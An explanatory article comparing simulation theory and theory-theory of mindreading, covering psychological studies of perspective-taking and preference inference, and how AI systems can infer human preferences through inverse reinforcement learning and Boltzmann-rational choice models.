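# Simulation and theory as ways for AI systems to infer human preferences

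## What is the difference between simulating a mind and having a theory of it?

Simulation and theory are two ways of working out what another person believes, wants or feels. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people rely on simulation or theory. The question now also matters for AI systems, which have to find out what people want in order to serve them. People rarely say this in full, so a system has to infer the rest. It can apply a theory, meaning general assumptions about how wants and beliefs produce choices, or it can simulate the person by running a process that stands in for them and taking its output as the answer. Philosophers call the ability to work out another's state of mind "mindreading". Psychologists often call it "theory of mind", which is an unfortunate term because it presupposes that people use a theory.

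Suppose you need a birthday present for your friend Nadia, who took up winter hiking in the autumn. You might reason from what you know about people and about her. Beginners at a hobby usually lack some of the equipment, and people like to receive things they would use but wouldn't buy for themselves. Nadia complains of cold hands and hates spending money on clothes, so you choose good gloves. Or you might put yourself in her place, imagine coming down off a wet ridge with numb fingers and unwrapping presents that evening, and notice which one pleases you most. You would very likely choose gloves again. The methods agree here, but they fail for different reasons. The reasoning fails if one of your generalisations is false, while the imagining fails if Nadia's tastes differ from yours in a way you forgot to allow for. You can miss that second kind of failure, because imagining your own reaction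 doesn't show you how hers would differ.

### Theory-theory and simulation theory

Theory-theory is the view that people read minds by applying general knowledge about how minds work, most of it unconscious. A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), is the "law of the practical syllogism": if someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will decide to perform the action. If you know that a neighbour wants a newspaper and believes that the corner shop sells it, you can use the law to predict that the neighbour will go there. Theory-theorists compare this knowledge to grammar, which speakers apply without being able to state the rules. They disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some think that children build it up much as scientists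 do, by testing and revising hypotheses, and others think that a good part of it is innate.

The word "theory" is used broadly in this debate. *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992), an attack on the simulation view, counts any internally stored body of information about a subject as a theory of it, even if the information is stored in the connection strengths of a neural network and nobody could write it out as rules. *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, also by Stich and Nichols, allows that this information may be false.

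Simulation theory is the view that people read minds by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed its modern form in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989. On the usual account, a person's decision-making system takes in beliefs and desires and sends its decisions to the system that controls the muscles. To simulate someone else, you disconnect the decision-making system from muscle control and give it pretend beliefs and desires in place of your own. Simulationists call this running the system "off-line". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank stands outside a café, wants a beer and believes that the café sells beer, so he decides to go in. You are somewhere else and not thirsty. You imagine having his desire and belief, your own system produces a pretend decision to go in, and you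 ascribe that decision to Frank. You do this using your ordinary decision-making process, without consulting a law about what people do when they want things.

Goldman's 2006 model divides simulation into three stages. The simulator runs the process, which produces a pretend state, then recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and finally judges that the other person is in the same kind of state. In the example of Nadia's present, you feel imagined pleasure at the gloves, recognise it as pleasure, and attribute it to her.

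Gordon has never accepted that simulation needs introspection, and his latest statement of the view, *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (Gordon, 2025), argues that introspection wastes effort. He proposes that the brain starts from one set of facts for oneself and everybody else, and makes a separate entry only when somebody's behaviour doesn't fit. For example, when a man absorbed in his phone walks into a deep puddle, an observer makes sense of this by leaving the puddle out of the facts the man is using to plan, while keeping every other fact shared. A machine could copy this arrangement with a planner and a list of exceptions, without any real introspection. Like Goldman's version, the arrangement is prone to egocentric error. A simulator that fails to notice a difference between itself and someone else will attribute to that person the belief or want it has, or would have, itself.

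In the café the desire was known and the behaviour was the thing to predict. Finding out what somebody wants means going in the opposite direction, and here simulation gets harder. Stich and Nichols describe how a simulationist would do it, with a stranger who walks up to your restaurant table and addresses you in a foreign language. You try out combinations of belief and desire on your own decision-making system until some of them yield that behaviour. Perhaps he wants to ask you something and thinks you speak only that language. He may want to impress you, or to make you laugh. If you know him to be a dour man, you can drop the joke, but plenty of candidates will survive everything you know about him. Goldman's simulator then assumes that the stranger is psychologically similar and picks the explanation that would be natural in his or her own case. Gordon has a close relative of this rule,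 the "principle of least pretending". So the simulator's own tastes enter the answer exactly where the evidence has run out. (A theorist faces the same surplus of explanations, and has to rank them by some general belief about what people tend to want.)

Stich and Nichols also illustrated the difference with a comparison that most later writers use. An aeronautical engineer who wants to know how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method also needs a little theory, since she must know which properties of the aeroplane to copy, but she gets the answer mainly by observing the model.

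Someone who only imagines testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel has no real object to show her how it behaves, so she can imagine its behaviour correctly only if she already has information about how aeroplanes behave. Imagining a person may be different, because you have a human decision-making system of your own that can serve as the model.

### What counts as simulating

For one mental state to simulate another, Goldman requires that it resemble the other and that this resemblance be one of its functions. Resemblance alone is not enough because it runs both ways. If you picture a yellow banana while Lisa looks at one, your mental image resembles her visual experience, but her experience also resembles your image, and it would be absurd to say that her seeing simulates your picturing. Goldman's requirement avoids this result because mental images plausibly have the function of resembling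 sight, and sight does not have the reverse function.

Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that Goldman's amended definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with Rosanna, a super-reasoner who knows everything about human vision. Rosanna calculates what Lisa's experience must be like and produces a perfect image of the banana. Because the image resembles Lisa's experience and has the function of resembling it, Rosanna has simulated Lisa under the amended definition. But she worked entirely by inference from a body of information, which is what theory-theorists say people do. Hurley instead requires a simulation to reuse the same kind of system that produced the original experience. Lisa's experience comes from the ordinary use of her visual system, and your image simulates it because it comes from a secondary use of yours. Rosanna produced her image by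 reasoning, without using her visual system, so she is a theorist however good the image is.

Goldman answered that reuse alone isn't enough for simulation. You might reuse your visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, but nobody would call that a simulation of what she sees. It is sensible to require both reuse and resemblance, as the encyclopedia's working definition does.

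Goldman came to distinguish two senses of "simulation". *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control* (Herschbach, 2008) explains them with a solar system and the weather. A scale model of the solar system replicates its target, because its planets move as the real ones do, and one can read the answer off the model. A weather program uses the laws of physics to compute successive descriptions of the atmosphere, but the computer itself goes through nothing that resembles a storm. Most people mean this second kind when they talk about a computer simulation, and philosophers classify it with theory. Saying that a machine "simulates" a person therefore leaves open whether it replicates a process or calculates a description of one.

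### The collapse argument

Some philosophers reject the distinction because they think simulation is itself a form of theory. Daniel Dennett gave the original argument in 1987, using the example of someone imagining they are a suspension bridge in a gale. Whether they picture themselves swaying a little or tearing apart depends on how much physics they know. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to hold another person's beliefs should work differently. Imitating a bridge or a person requires knowing something about it, and he took that knowledge to be a theory or close to one.

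Heal and Goldman replied that Dennett had chosen a target nothing like the simulator. Imitating a bridge does require a theory of bridges, but a person can imitate another person and reach the same result by running a similar mental process, without a theory of how it works. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Goldman's two conditions for this: the simulator must start from the same states as the target, or relevantly similar ones, and the same sort of process must drive both.

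Frank Jackson objected to this in 1999. He argued that if simulation works only between similar minds, then whenever I simulate you, I have to assume that you are similar to me. That assumption rests on a general principle, roughly that human beings are psychologically alike, and such a principle is a piece of theory. The reply is that the similarity has to exist, but the simulator needn't believe in it or even have thought about it.

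This seems right as a defence of simulation as a distinct process, but it is less helpful to anyone deciding whether to trust the result. Salt dissolves whether or not anyone understands chemistry, but a cook who wants to predict whether an unfamiliar white powder will dissolve could use some chemistry. A person simulating a friend can rely on an unexamined likeness between them because it is usually there. The builders of a machine can't assume that likeness, so they need reasons to think its process resembles the person's in the respects that matter.

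In their reply, Heal and Goldman also concede to Dennett that a theory must guide the simulation when simulator and target are radically different, which matters a good deal for machines. If a machine's planner has never been cold, tired or embarrassed, putting it in Nadia's position will show what the planner would choose there, rather than what Nadia would. Somebody has to correct for the difference, and a list of the ways in which human beings differ from the machine is at least a partial theory of human beings. Likeness is a matter of degree and depends on the task. A route planner may be good at predicting which of two streets a commuter will take but hopeless at predicting whether the same commuter will stop at a bakery.

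*Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) presents a version of the collapse argument that is harder to answer and comes from the simulationist side. Heal starts from the best available account of unconscious knowledge, on which a person tacitly knows a theory if they have an inner component for each of its principles, and changing a component changes exactly the predictions that depend on the matching principle. She then asks the reader to imagine unhooking their own heart and experimenting on it to find out how a friend's heart will respond to three flights of stairs. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each contribute to the result, and altering any of them alters a whole family of predictions. By this definition, the heart is a tacit theory of hearts, and a mind run off-line is a tacit theory of minds in the same way.

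Philosophers have tried several ways to keep simulation from collapsing into theory. Davies suggests that the simulator imagines the world as the other person believes it to be ("the shop is shut") rather than imagining having a belief about it ("I believe that the shop is shut"). The mechanism then moves from one thought about shops to another, so it contains no principles of psychology. Heal finds this insufficient because the simulation still begins and ends with a thought about somebody else's mind. Robins has since argued that nothing saves Goldman's version of simulation from collapse.

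According to Stich and Nichols, simulation theory is right if the information that drives a prediction is in the system one uses for one's own decisions, and theory-theory is right if it is anywhere else. Heal objects that, by this criterion, someone who carried a spare mind for experiments would count as having a theory, while someone who ran the same experiments on their only mind would not. She doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on this difference.

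Heal avoids the problem by no longer treating it as a question about inner mechanisms. She holds that thinking about other people's thoughts extends our ability to think about what those thoughts are about, so nobody could have a theory of thoughts about money that was wholly separate from a grasp of money. Whether or not her view settles the philosophical question, it goes with a division of labour that is easier to use.

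Simulation, she proposes, covers rational thought, in which one state leads to another because of what the states are about. You know that a colleague wants sushi and believes that a phone call to a certain restaurant will bring some. Think it through in the colleague's place and you arrive at the phone call with no further knowledge of psychology. But suppose the colleague has taken a drug, and you want to know what state of mind will follow. There is nothing to think through, since the drug acts as a mere cause and gives nobody a reason for anything. You need information about what the drug does to people. (You could swallow some yourself, but that isn't mental simulation.)

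What people want falls on both sides of Heal's line. If a person plans to spend January on a ridge, you can work out that she will want gloves by reasoning as she would. But her dislike of the feel of wool, which she can't bear, is a brute fact about her, and you can't discover it by thinking from her position if wool feels fine to you.

Heal accepts that people know some general psychology, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she suspects that no one has a theory that states what specific beliefs will lead to when combined with a specific desire, because too much depends on what happens to be relevant. For example, a rule might say that little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone can think of a situation in which finding a dollar would make him miserable, but nobody has a list of all such situations. Simulationists say that people catch the exceptions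 by imagining themselves as Jimmy. Stich and Nichols replied to arguments of this type that a body of knowledge may exist even if it is hard to put into words. After decades of effort, linguists could not write out a complete grammar of a single natural language, yet no one concludes that speakers judge sentences by simulation.

### From people to machines

Applying the distinction to AI requires three terms. A preference is wanting one outcome more than another, as when Nadia would rather have gloves than a mug. A reward function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, such as 8 for the gloves, 5 for a scarf and 1 for the mug. A policy is a rule for what an agent does, or how likely each action is, in each situation. It describes the agent's behaviour but not the reasons for it. In a certain shop, for example, Nadia takes the gloves seven times in ten,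 the scarf twice and the mug once.

The choice model is the assumed link from preferences to behaviour, including the mistakes people make. If Nadia leaves with the mug, a model in which people always take what they most want implies that she must have wanted it. She may instead have taken it by mistake if the model allows for haste and bad lighting.

A machine is doing theory-based inference when it starts from a stated choice model and reasons back from behaviour to preferences. If it recovers a reward function, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning. The law of the practical syllogism is a crude choice model that covers all human error with the phrase "other things being equal".

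The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called this kind of reasoning "inverse planning". An observer sees an action and asks which goals would have led a planner to produce it. Their account is a formal version of theory-theory, in which the observer inverts a theory of rational action, but they granted that observers could instead invert their own planning process. Gordon responds to this concession by asking why a brain would use resources to store a model of a planner when it already has a planner. The question has some force for humans observing one another, but a machine could need a separate model because its own planner may be the wrong model of a human.

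In simulation by reuse, the machine version of what Gordon recommends, a machine models another agent by feeding that agent's situation into the decision process it uses for itself. Polceanu and Buche (2014), in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework*, describe an early example in which an animated mouse, Max, interprets the behaviour of another mouse, Morris, through its own representations of movement and action. They also describe robots that map a human's movements onto their own skeletons to infer what the human is trying to do. Max would pass Hurley's test, since the two mice are built alike. The robots pass only half of it, because they reuse their own machinery but a different kind of machinery produced the human's movement. Polceanu and Buche judge that such systems do well in familiar surroundings among agents like themselves, and that finding a workable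 mapping gets harder as the differences grow. They conclude that an agent must also be able to build separate models of whatever is unlike it. Reuse has a further drawback if designers keep changing the system, because changing how it makes its own decisions also changes its predictions about Nadia, even though she has not changed.

Simulation by imitation models people with a system trained to reproduce their behaviour, whatever process it uses inside. The familiar example is a language model that answers a questionnaire as a certain sort of voter would. Such a system primarily learns a policy. Its successes can't show whether it is a simulation or a theory in the philosophical sense, because Rosanna's image of the banana was perfect too. If the network stores information about people that plays no part in any decisions of its own, Stich and Nichols would say that it has a theory of them,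 in their wide sense, and the everyday word "simulation" would be misleading. If the same machinery also drives the system's own decisions, their test favours calling it a simulation.

An emulation is a hypothetical copy of a particular person's brain or decision process, detailed enough to respond as that person would. No one has built one. It would be the closest equivalent to putting the actual aeroplane in the wind tunnel, and being a copy, it would have the likeness to the person that Heal and Goldman's reply to Dennett depends on. But a machine that kept an emulation to consult would also be carrying Heal's spare mind, so even the most faithful simulation would count as a theory under Stich and Nichols's rule. This is a good reason not to use the labels to decide which method to trust. Goldman's two conditions are more useful. Copying the process meets only one of them, because the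 copy must also start from the right states. If Nadia bought herself gloves on Tuesday and her emulation lacks that information, it will still ask for gloves.

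## How do people work out what others want, and how accurate are they?

People seem to use both simulation and theory. The two fail for different reasons, so psychologists tell them apart mainly by the mistakes people make. Whichever method they use, people tend to be rather less accurate than they might expect.

### Egocentric errors and paired deficits

The best-known egocentric error is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that other people know what only you know. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, used an existing test of it. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister moves it to a red container and rearranges the room. Participants then estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each of four containers. In four experiments, participants who had no special instructions gave the red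 container an average probability of between 21 and 39 percent, although Vicki has no reason to favour it. Some of this may be guessing, since dividing the chances evenly would give it 25 percent.

People make a similar error about opinions and choices. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The False Consensus Effect*, reported four studies in which people thought a response was more common if they would give it themselves. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of a group of college students, 30 percent of whom believed in technologically advanced aliens. The believers thought about 60 percent of their peers agreed with them. Neither teaching people about this error nor paying them well for accuracy seems to remove it.

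Simulation easily explains egocentric errors as failures to allow for differences between yourself and the other person. But someone relying on a theory could make the same mistake by generalising from her own case alone, so these errors are consistent with simulation but don't prove that people use it.

Paired deficits are potentially better evidence. If people recognise an emotion by partly recreating it in themselves, then someone who can no longer feel it properly should also have trouble recognising it in others. Researchers looked for this pattern in Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that gradually destroys brain tissue. *Problems with Social Cognition and Decision-Making in Huntington's Disease* describes early studies in which patients had trouble with disgust in smells and tastes as well as in voices and faces. *Cognitive Dysfunction in Repeat Expansion Diseases* describes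 a study in which people who carried the gene but did not yet have symptoms were significantly worse at recognising disgust, but not any other emotion. Patients with such deficits still remember what each emotion is, even though they can't recognise it when they see it. This is hard for theory-theory to explain, because the patients' general knowledge about disgust seems to have survived.

Several later studies failed to find the special problem with disgust, and a systematic review found that patients with symptoms most consistently had trouble recognising anger, followed closely by disgust. Many studies also found changes in what patients themselves feel, but according to *Abnormal Visual Scanning of Emotionally Evocative Natural Scenes in Huntington's Disease*, these findings vary with the type of stimulus. The disease also spreads through much of the brain, so it could damage feeling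 and recognition separately. People born unable to feel pain allow a cleaner version of the same test. Even the early results only concern recognising a feeling as it happens, not working out a preference, such as what Nadia would like for her birthday.

### The argument from error

Rebecca Saxe, who later helped develop the inverse-planning account, accepts that simulation can explain the curse of knowledge, but argues in *Against simulation* (2005) that other mistakes can only come from a theory. She compares them to mistakes in everyday physics. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide, many people draw a path that keeps curving, because they believe that curved motion continues by itself. Almost nobody draws a path that bends the other way. If they had sent a toy tube down a model slide instead, their errors would have fallen evenly on both sides of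 the right answer. Saxe concludes that when people's errors all lean in the direction that one of their beliefs would predict, they are using that belief.

Her clearest example is an experiment that Ruffman published in 1996. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both see that a bead from the round dish goes into an opaque bag, but only the child knows it is green. The experimenter asks the child what colour the adult thinks the bead is. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who forgot to set her own knowledge aside would say green. The four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. They seem to have applied the false rule that anyone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it.

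Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in their marriage, and then to predict each other's answers. The spouses took responsibility for good and bad events about equally, but each expected the other to claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad. If they had simply simulated their partners with their own minds, they should have predicted the same even-handedness they had just shown. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias.

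Saxe also cites evidence that two-year-olds can reason correctly about a person whose desires differ from their own, but need at least another year before they can do this with beliefs. Children this young already have both beliefs and desires, so Saxe argues that they must acquire the concept of belief later. A simulator that merely ran its own mind on someone else's situation would have no obvious reason to master desires first.

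Simulationists usually reply that people simulate properly but start from the wrong inputs. Saxe answers that this doesn't explain why the inputs are wrong in this particular pattern. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds to her objection, both for adults who expect others to be more rational or more cynical than they are and for children's errors about false beliefs.

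Simulationists can plausibly explain some of the adult errors. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, many ordinary people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks, and most people who hear about this are surprised. Someone who imagines the scene doesn't feel the pressure of an experimenter standing over them, and if they leave that pressure out every time, they will underestimate obedience every time. Simulation can produce errors that all go in the same direction, so such errors don't by themselves show that somebody used a theory.

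The bead experiment is harder to explain this way, because forgetting to adjust an input would make the child say green. Nichols and Stich suggested in 2003 that we should presume people use simulation where they predict others accurately and something else where they don't. Saxe rejects this, arguing that people keep a rule of thumb because it usually gives the right answer. All of these errors can be explained if people use general beliefs about minds to decide what to put into a simulation and how to correct the result. Many researchers now hold some version of this mixed account. But as Saxe points out, simulation then loses much of its original appeal, which was that it needed no theory of minds.

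### Reasoning backwards from choices

People can also use a theory of choice fairly systematically to infer what others want. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

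To make such inferences exact, they start from a choice model. The value of an option to the chooser is the sum of the values of its contents, and the probability of choosing option *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(U*j*) / Σ exp(U*k*),

where U*j* is the value of that option and the sum runs over all the options on offer. Better options are more likely, but the chooser can still take a worse one. The observer then uses Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to work backwards from the choice to the values.

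Suppose each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the observer starts by giving each kind a 40 percent chance of being worth 2. The chooser takes candy X over candies A and B. If all three were worth 1, the chance of that choice would be one in three. If X were worth 2 and the others 1, it would be 58 percent. After weighing every combination of values, the observer should raise the probability that X is worth 2 from 40 to 56 percent. If A had been the only alternative, the probability would rise to 51 percent. If every bag on offer had contained an X, it would stay at 40 percent, because the chooser would have got an X whichever bag they took.

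In their first experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 85 undergraduates to order cards showing 47 such choices by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X. Half the students saw bags of candy, while the other half saw sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X. The model's order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average human order for candy and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would mean identical orders. The researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the answers.

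The researchers compared the model with a checklist of ten features, such as how many items the person had passed up, weighted to fit the students' rankings. On choices left out of the fitting, the checklist's average correlations were only 0.77 and 0.69. But in the shock condition, a one-feature checklist fitted to each person's own rankings did better than the model for 21 of the 39 people analysed. Choosing between electric shocks is unusual, so some of them may have used a shortcut.

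A second experiment, with 160 people online, tested a case where two sensible rules of thumb conflict. One person picks a bag with candies X and A and passes up four other candies, while another picks a bag with only X and passes up two. The first person gave up more for X, but the second had fewer other reasons to choose the bag. The model predicts that the second person likes X more, and participants thought so too. In a third experiment, people did not expect others always to choose what was best for themselves, so their informal model of choice evidently allows for mistakes.

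Observers reason in much the same way when they watch somebody walk between food trucks. These findings don't settle the dispute with simulation theory, since a simulator can also work backwards by trial and error, as with the stranger at the restaurant table. They also don't show that people are accurate, because the choosers in these experiments were hypothetical and had no real preferences to check the observers' answers against.

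### Does trying to take someone's perspective help?

Most people expect that imagining themselves in another person's position makes their judgments about that person more accurate. Eyal and colleagues described some of their experiments to 336 people, and 68 percent predicted that participants who did this would be more accurate, while only 16 percent predicted that they would be less accurate.

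The first 15 experiments were about strangers. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces, postures or just eyes, or watched videos and tried to spot fake smiles and lies. One group read an instruction to adopt the person's perspective, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person", and a control group did not. The perspective-takers reported trying harder to see things from the other side and took longer, but they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss varied between experiments, and in one of the three on fake smiles they did better than the control group.

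A photograph of a stranger gives people little information, so nine further experiments used real pairs, either couples or strangers who had just had a short conversation. They predicted each other's opinions, or how the other would rate films, jokes, videos or works of art. In two of these experiments, romantic partners predicted how much the other liked 37 activities, such as bowling, playing tennis and doing the dishes, on a seven-point scale. In the first, there was no real difference between the average error of perspective-takers (1.15 points) and that of the control group (1.21). In the second, perspective-takers were significantly less accurate, with an average error of 1.33 points against 1.13 for the control group. When Eyal and colleagues pooled all 25 of their experiments, including a final one on conversation, perspective-taking reduced accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95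 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

These experiments show that making an extra effort to imagine another person's perspective doesn't help people predict what that person thinks or feels. Eyal and colleagues think this is because people who shift perspective replace their own view with other information that is no more accurate. The experiments don't show that simulation fails, because people in the control groups had to make the same predictions, and many of them may have imagined themselves in the other person's place without being told to.

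In seven of the experiments with pairs, another group had to assume that the other person saw everything as they did. Their predictions became more egocentric but not significantly less accurate. Hoch (1987) had already found something similar in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*. He asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse, and worked out how much weight they should have given to their own views. Overall, 65 percent would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own views more. But 63 percent of those predicting consumers projected their own views too much, compared with 24 percent of those predicting a spouse and 16 percent of those predicting fellow students.

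Simulation works well when the other person is like you, even if you do it lazily. Spouses and classmates share many attitudes, and Hoch's participants were poor at finding and using other information about them. *Accuracy and Bias in Perceptions of Spouses' Life-Sustaining Medical Treatment Preferences* reports the same habit in people married to patients with kidney failure, who judged the patients' wishes largely by what they themselves wanted for the patient and by what patients typically want. This made them modestly accurate, which is not very reassuring when the decision is whether to keep someone alive.

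### Asking, and borrowing someone else's experience

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues tried giving people better information. They recruited 104 couples, together for ten years on average, and had one partner predict the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. The perspective-takers first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partner didn't give numerical ratings, so those who asked had to turn what they heard into numbers afterwards.

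| What the predictor did | Average error (points) | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Took the partner's perspective | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 |

The most interesting result is how badly people did without asking. After ten years together, those who imagined a day in their partner's life got four of the 20 right, when random guessing would get about three. Those who asked did better, unsurprisingly, since they had heard the answers. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, partly because the study used statements whose answers don't predict one another. In ordinary life, people can often use one answer to help predict another.

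New information can also come from a third person. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the stranger's report halved the error, yet 75 percent of the women thought the profile would have been more useful. The speed-dating result comes from only 25 women, but a second study found a similar effect. In that study, 88 students predicted how they would feel about an unflattering assessment of their personality, and the error was 63 percent smaller with a stranger's report. A later project in the same line of research, funded by the National Science Foundation, replicated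 the results in Korea. It also found that strangers' reports were as useful as friends', although people expected friends' to be better.

These women were predicting their own feelings, so they had the best possible simulator, yet they still did worse than someone with a single report from a stranger. They had to imagine the date, while the stranger had been on it and was similar enough to the others for her result to carry over. Zhou and colleagues found much the same in 2017, when they asked people to guess somebody's emotional reactions to a series of pictures. People who saw the pictures themselves were far more accurate than people who watched a video of the other person's face. The people who saw the pictures were also simulating, but with the right input. This would stop working if the two people differed enough. For example, a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded learns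 rather little about what it is like to have been blind from birth.

*Through a looking glass, darkly* (Epley and Eyal, 2019) reviews this research and concludes that the most widely effective way to improve accuracy is to ask the other person directly. People don't seem to notice how much asking helps. In the experiment with couples, those who had discussed every statement were no more confident in their predictions than those who had discussed none. On average, participants thought nearly 14 of their 20 predictions were exactly right, but about six were.

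## How does a machine infer preferences from an explicit theory of the chooser?

A machine can infer preferences from choices much as people do when they judge how much somebody likes a candy. It needs a model of how preferences lead to choices and a way to work backwards from the choices to the preferences. This is easier when the person makes a single choice between a few bags of candy. Most everyday actions are steps towards something else, so a machine that watches people has to interpret whole sequences of actions.

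### From rewards to behaviour and back

Omar has a kettle for tea beside his desk, but the coffee machine is two floors up. Researchers describe a problem like his with states, actions and rewards. A state covers everything that matters to the decision, such as which floor Omar is on and what is in his cup. An action takes him from one state to another, and sometimes the result depends partly on chance. Rewards are numbers he receives along the way. Suppose he gets 6 for coffee, 4 for tea and −1.5 for each flight of stairs he climbs.

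The forward problem is to find the policy that collects the most total reward. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for solving it, usually by trial and error. For Omar, the total reward is 6 − 3 = 3 for coffee and 4 for tea, so his best policy is to drink tea, even though he likes coffee more. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from Omar's tea drinking and searches for rewards that would explain it.

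Ng and Russell (2000) formalized the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and gave three algorithms for it. They argued that the reward function is a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task than the policy (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Suppose Omar prefers coffee but has tea because the kettle is closer. If his office moves the coffee machine next to the kettle, a machine that has copied his policy will keep making him tea, while one that has learned his rewards will switch to coffee.

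But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Omar's tea drinking fits the numbers above, and it also fits a reward of 4 for tea and 1 for coffee, with no penalty for the stairs. It even fits a reward of zero for everything, because then every policy, including drinking tea, is equally good.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a policy optimal. Label the actions so that action 1 is whatever the agent does in each state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action *a*,

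(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each state, and each P gives the probabilities of moving from any state to any other under one action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps following the policy. So the condition means that, in every state, the agent's usual action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. If R is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition always holds.

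Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal by favouring those under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and those that are small and are zero in most states. This gives a definite answer that a computer can find quickly. But the rule is one of convenience, and people may have many preferences or like their favourite option only slightly more than the next best.

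Watching the same person in different surroundings helps more. If Omar starts choosing coffee once the coffee machine is beside the kettle, the stairs must have been putting him off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that what a machine learns about someone will carry over to a new environment if actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments where it watched that person. This holds even though the machine hasn't completely determined the reward function.

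### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose both drinks are on the same counter and Omar takes coffee on eight days out of ten. If he always chose what was best for him, the drinks would have to be exactly equal in value, because otherwise he would never switch. A more natural reading is that he prefers coffee but doesn't always choose it. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. It is a poor assumption that people always choose what is best for them.

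The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, a choice model in which better options are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur. It adds one quantity, β, to the formula that Jern and colleagues used for candies and boxed lunches:

P(*a*) = exp(βQ(*a*)) / Σ exp(βQ(*b*)).

Q(*a*) is the total reward Omar can expect if he takes action *a* now and chooses well afterwards, so it accounts for things like stairs. β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and when β is large he almost never picks the worse one.

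Omar's record now yields a number. Dividing the probability of coffee by the probability of tea cancels the sum and leaves exp(β × gap), where the gap is how much more coffee is worth to him. The observed ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the gap is ln 4 / β. That is 1.39 if β is 1, and 2.77 if β is 0.5. His behaviour alone can't separate these cases. He may like coffee a little more and choose fairly carefully, or like it a lot more and choose carelessly. (The problem is worse if β isn't the only unknown, and there is an impossibility theorem about it.)

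A reward of zero for both drinks no longer explains every pattern of choices. It would make the drinks equally likely to be chosen, so exactly eight coffees in ten choices would occur about 4 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if coffee's reward were 1.39 higher and β = 1. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point against the common claim that a constant reward can explain any behaviour. Adding the same amount to both rewards still doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the machine can learn only the difference between the rewards.

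The machine can infer how much Omar prefers coffee only because he sometimes makes mistakes. If he took coffee every day, the machine would learn that coffee was better but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose a machine knows only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always picking the best genre, shrinks towards zero. It can then learn which genre is best, but no method guarantees that it will learn how much better. If the viewer's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, and the machine knows β, it can recover the differences between the genres' rewards by counting how often the viewer picks each one.

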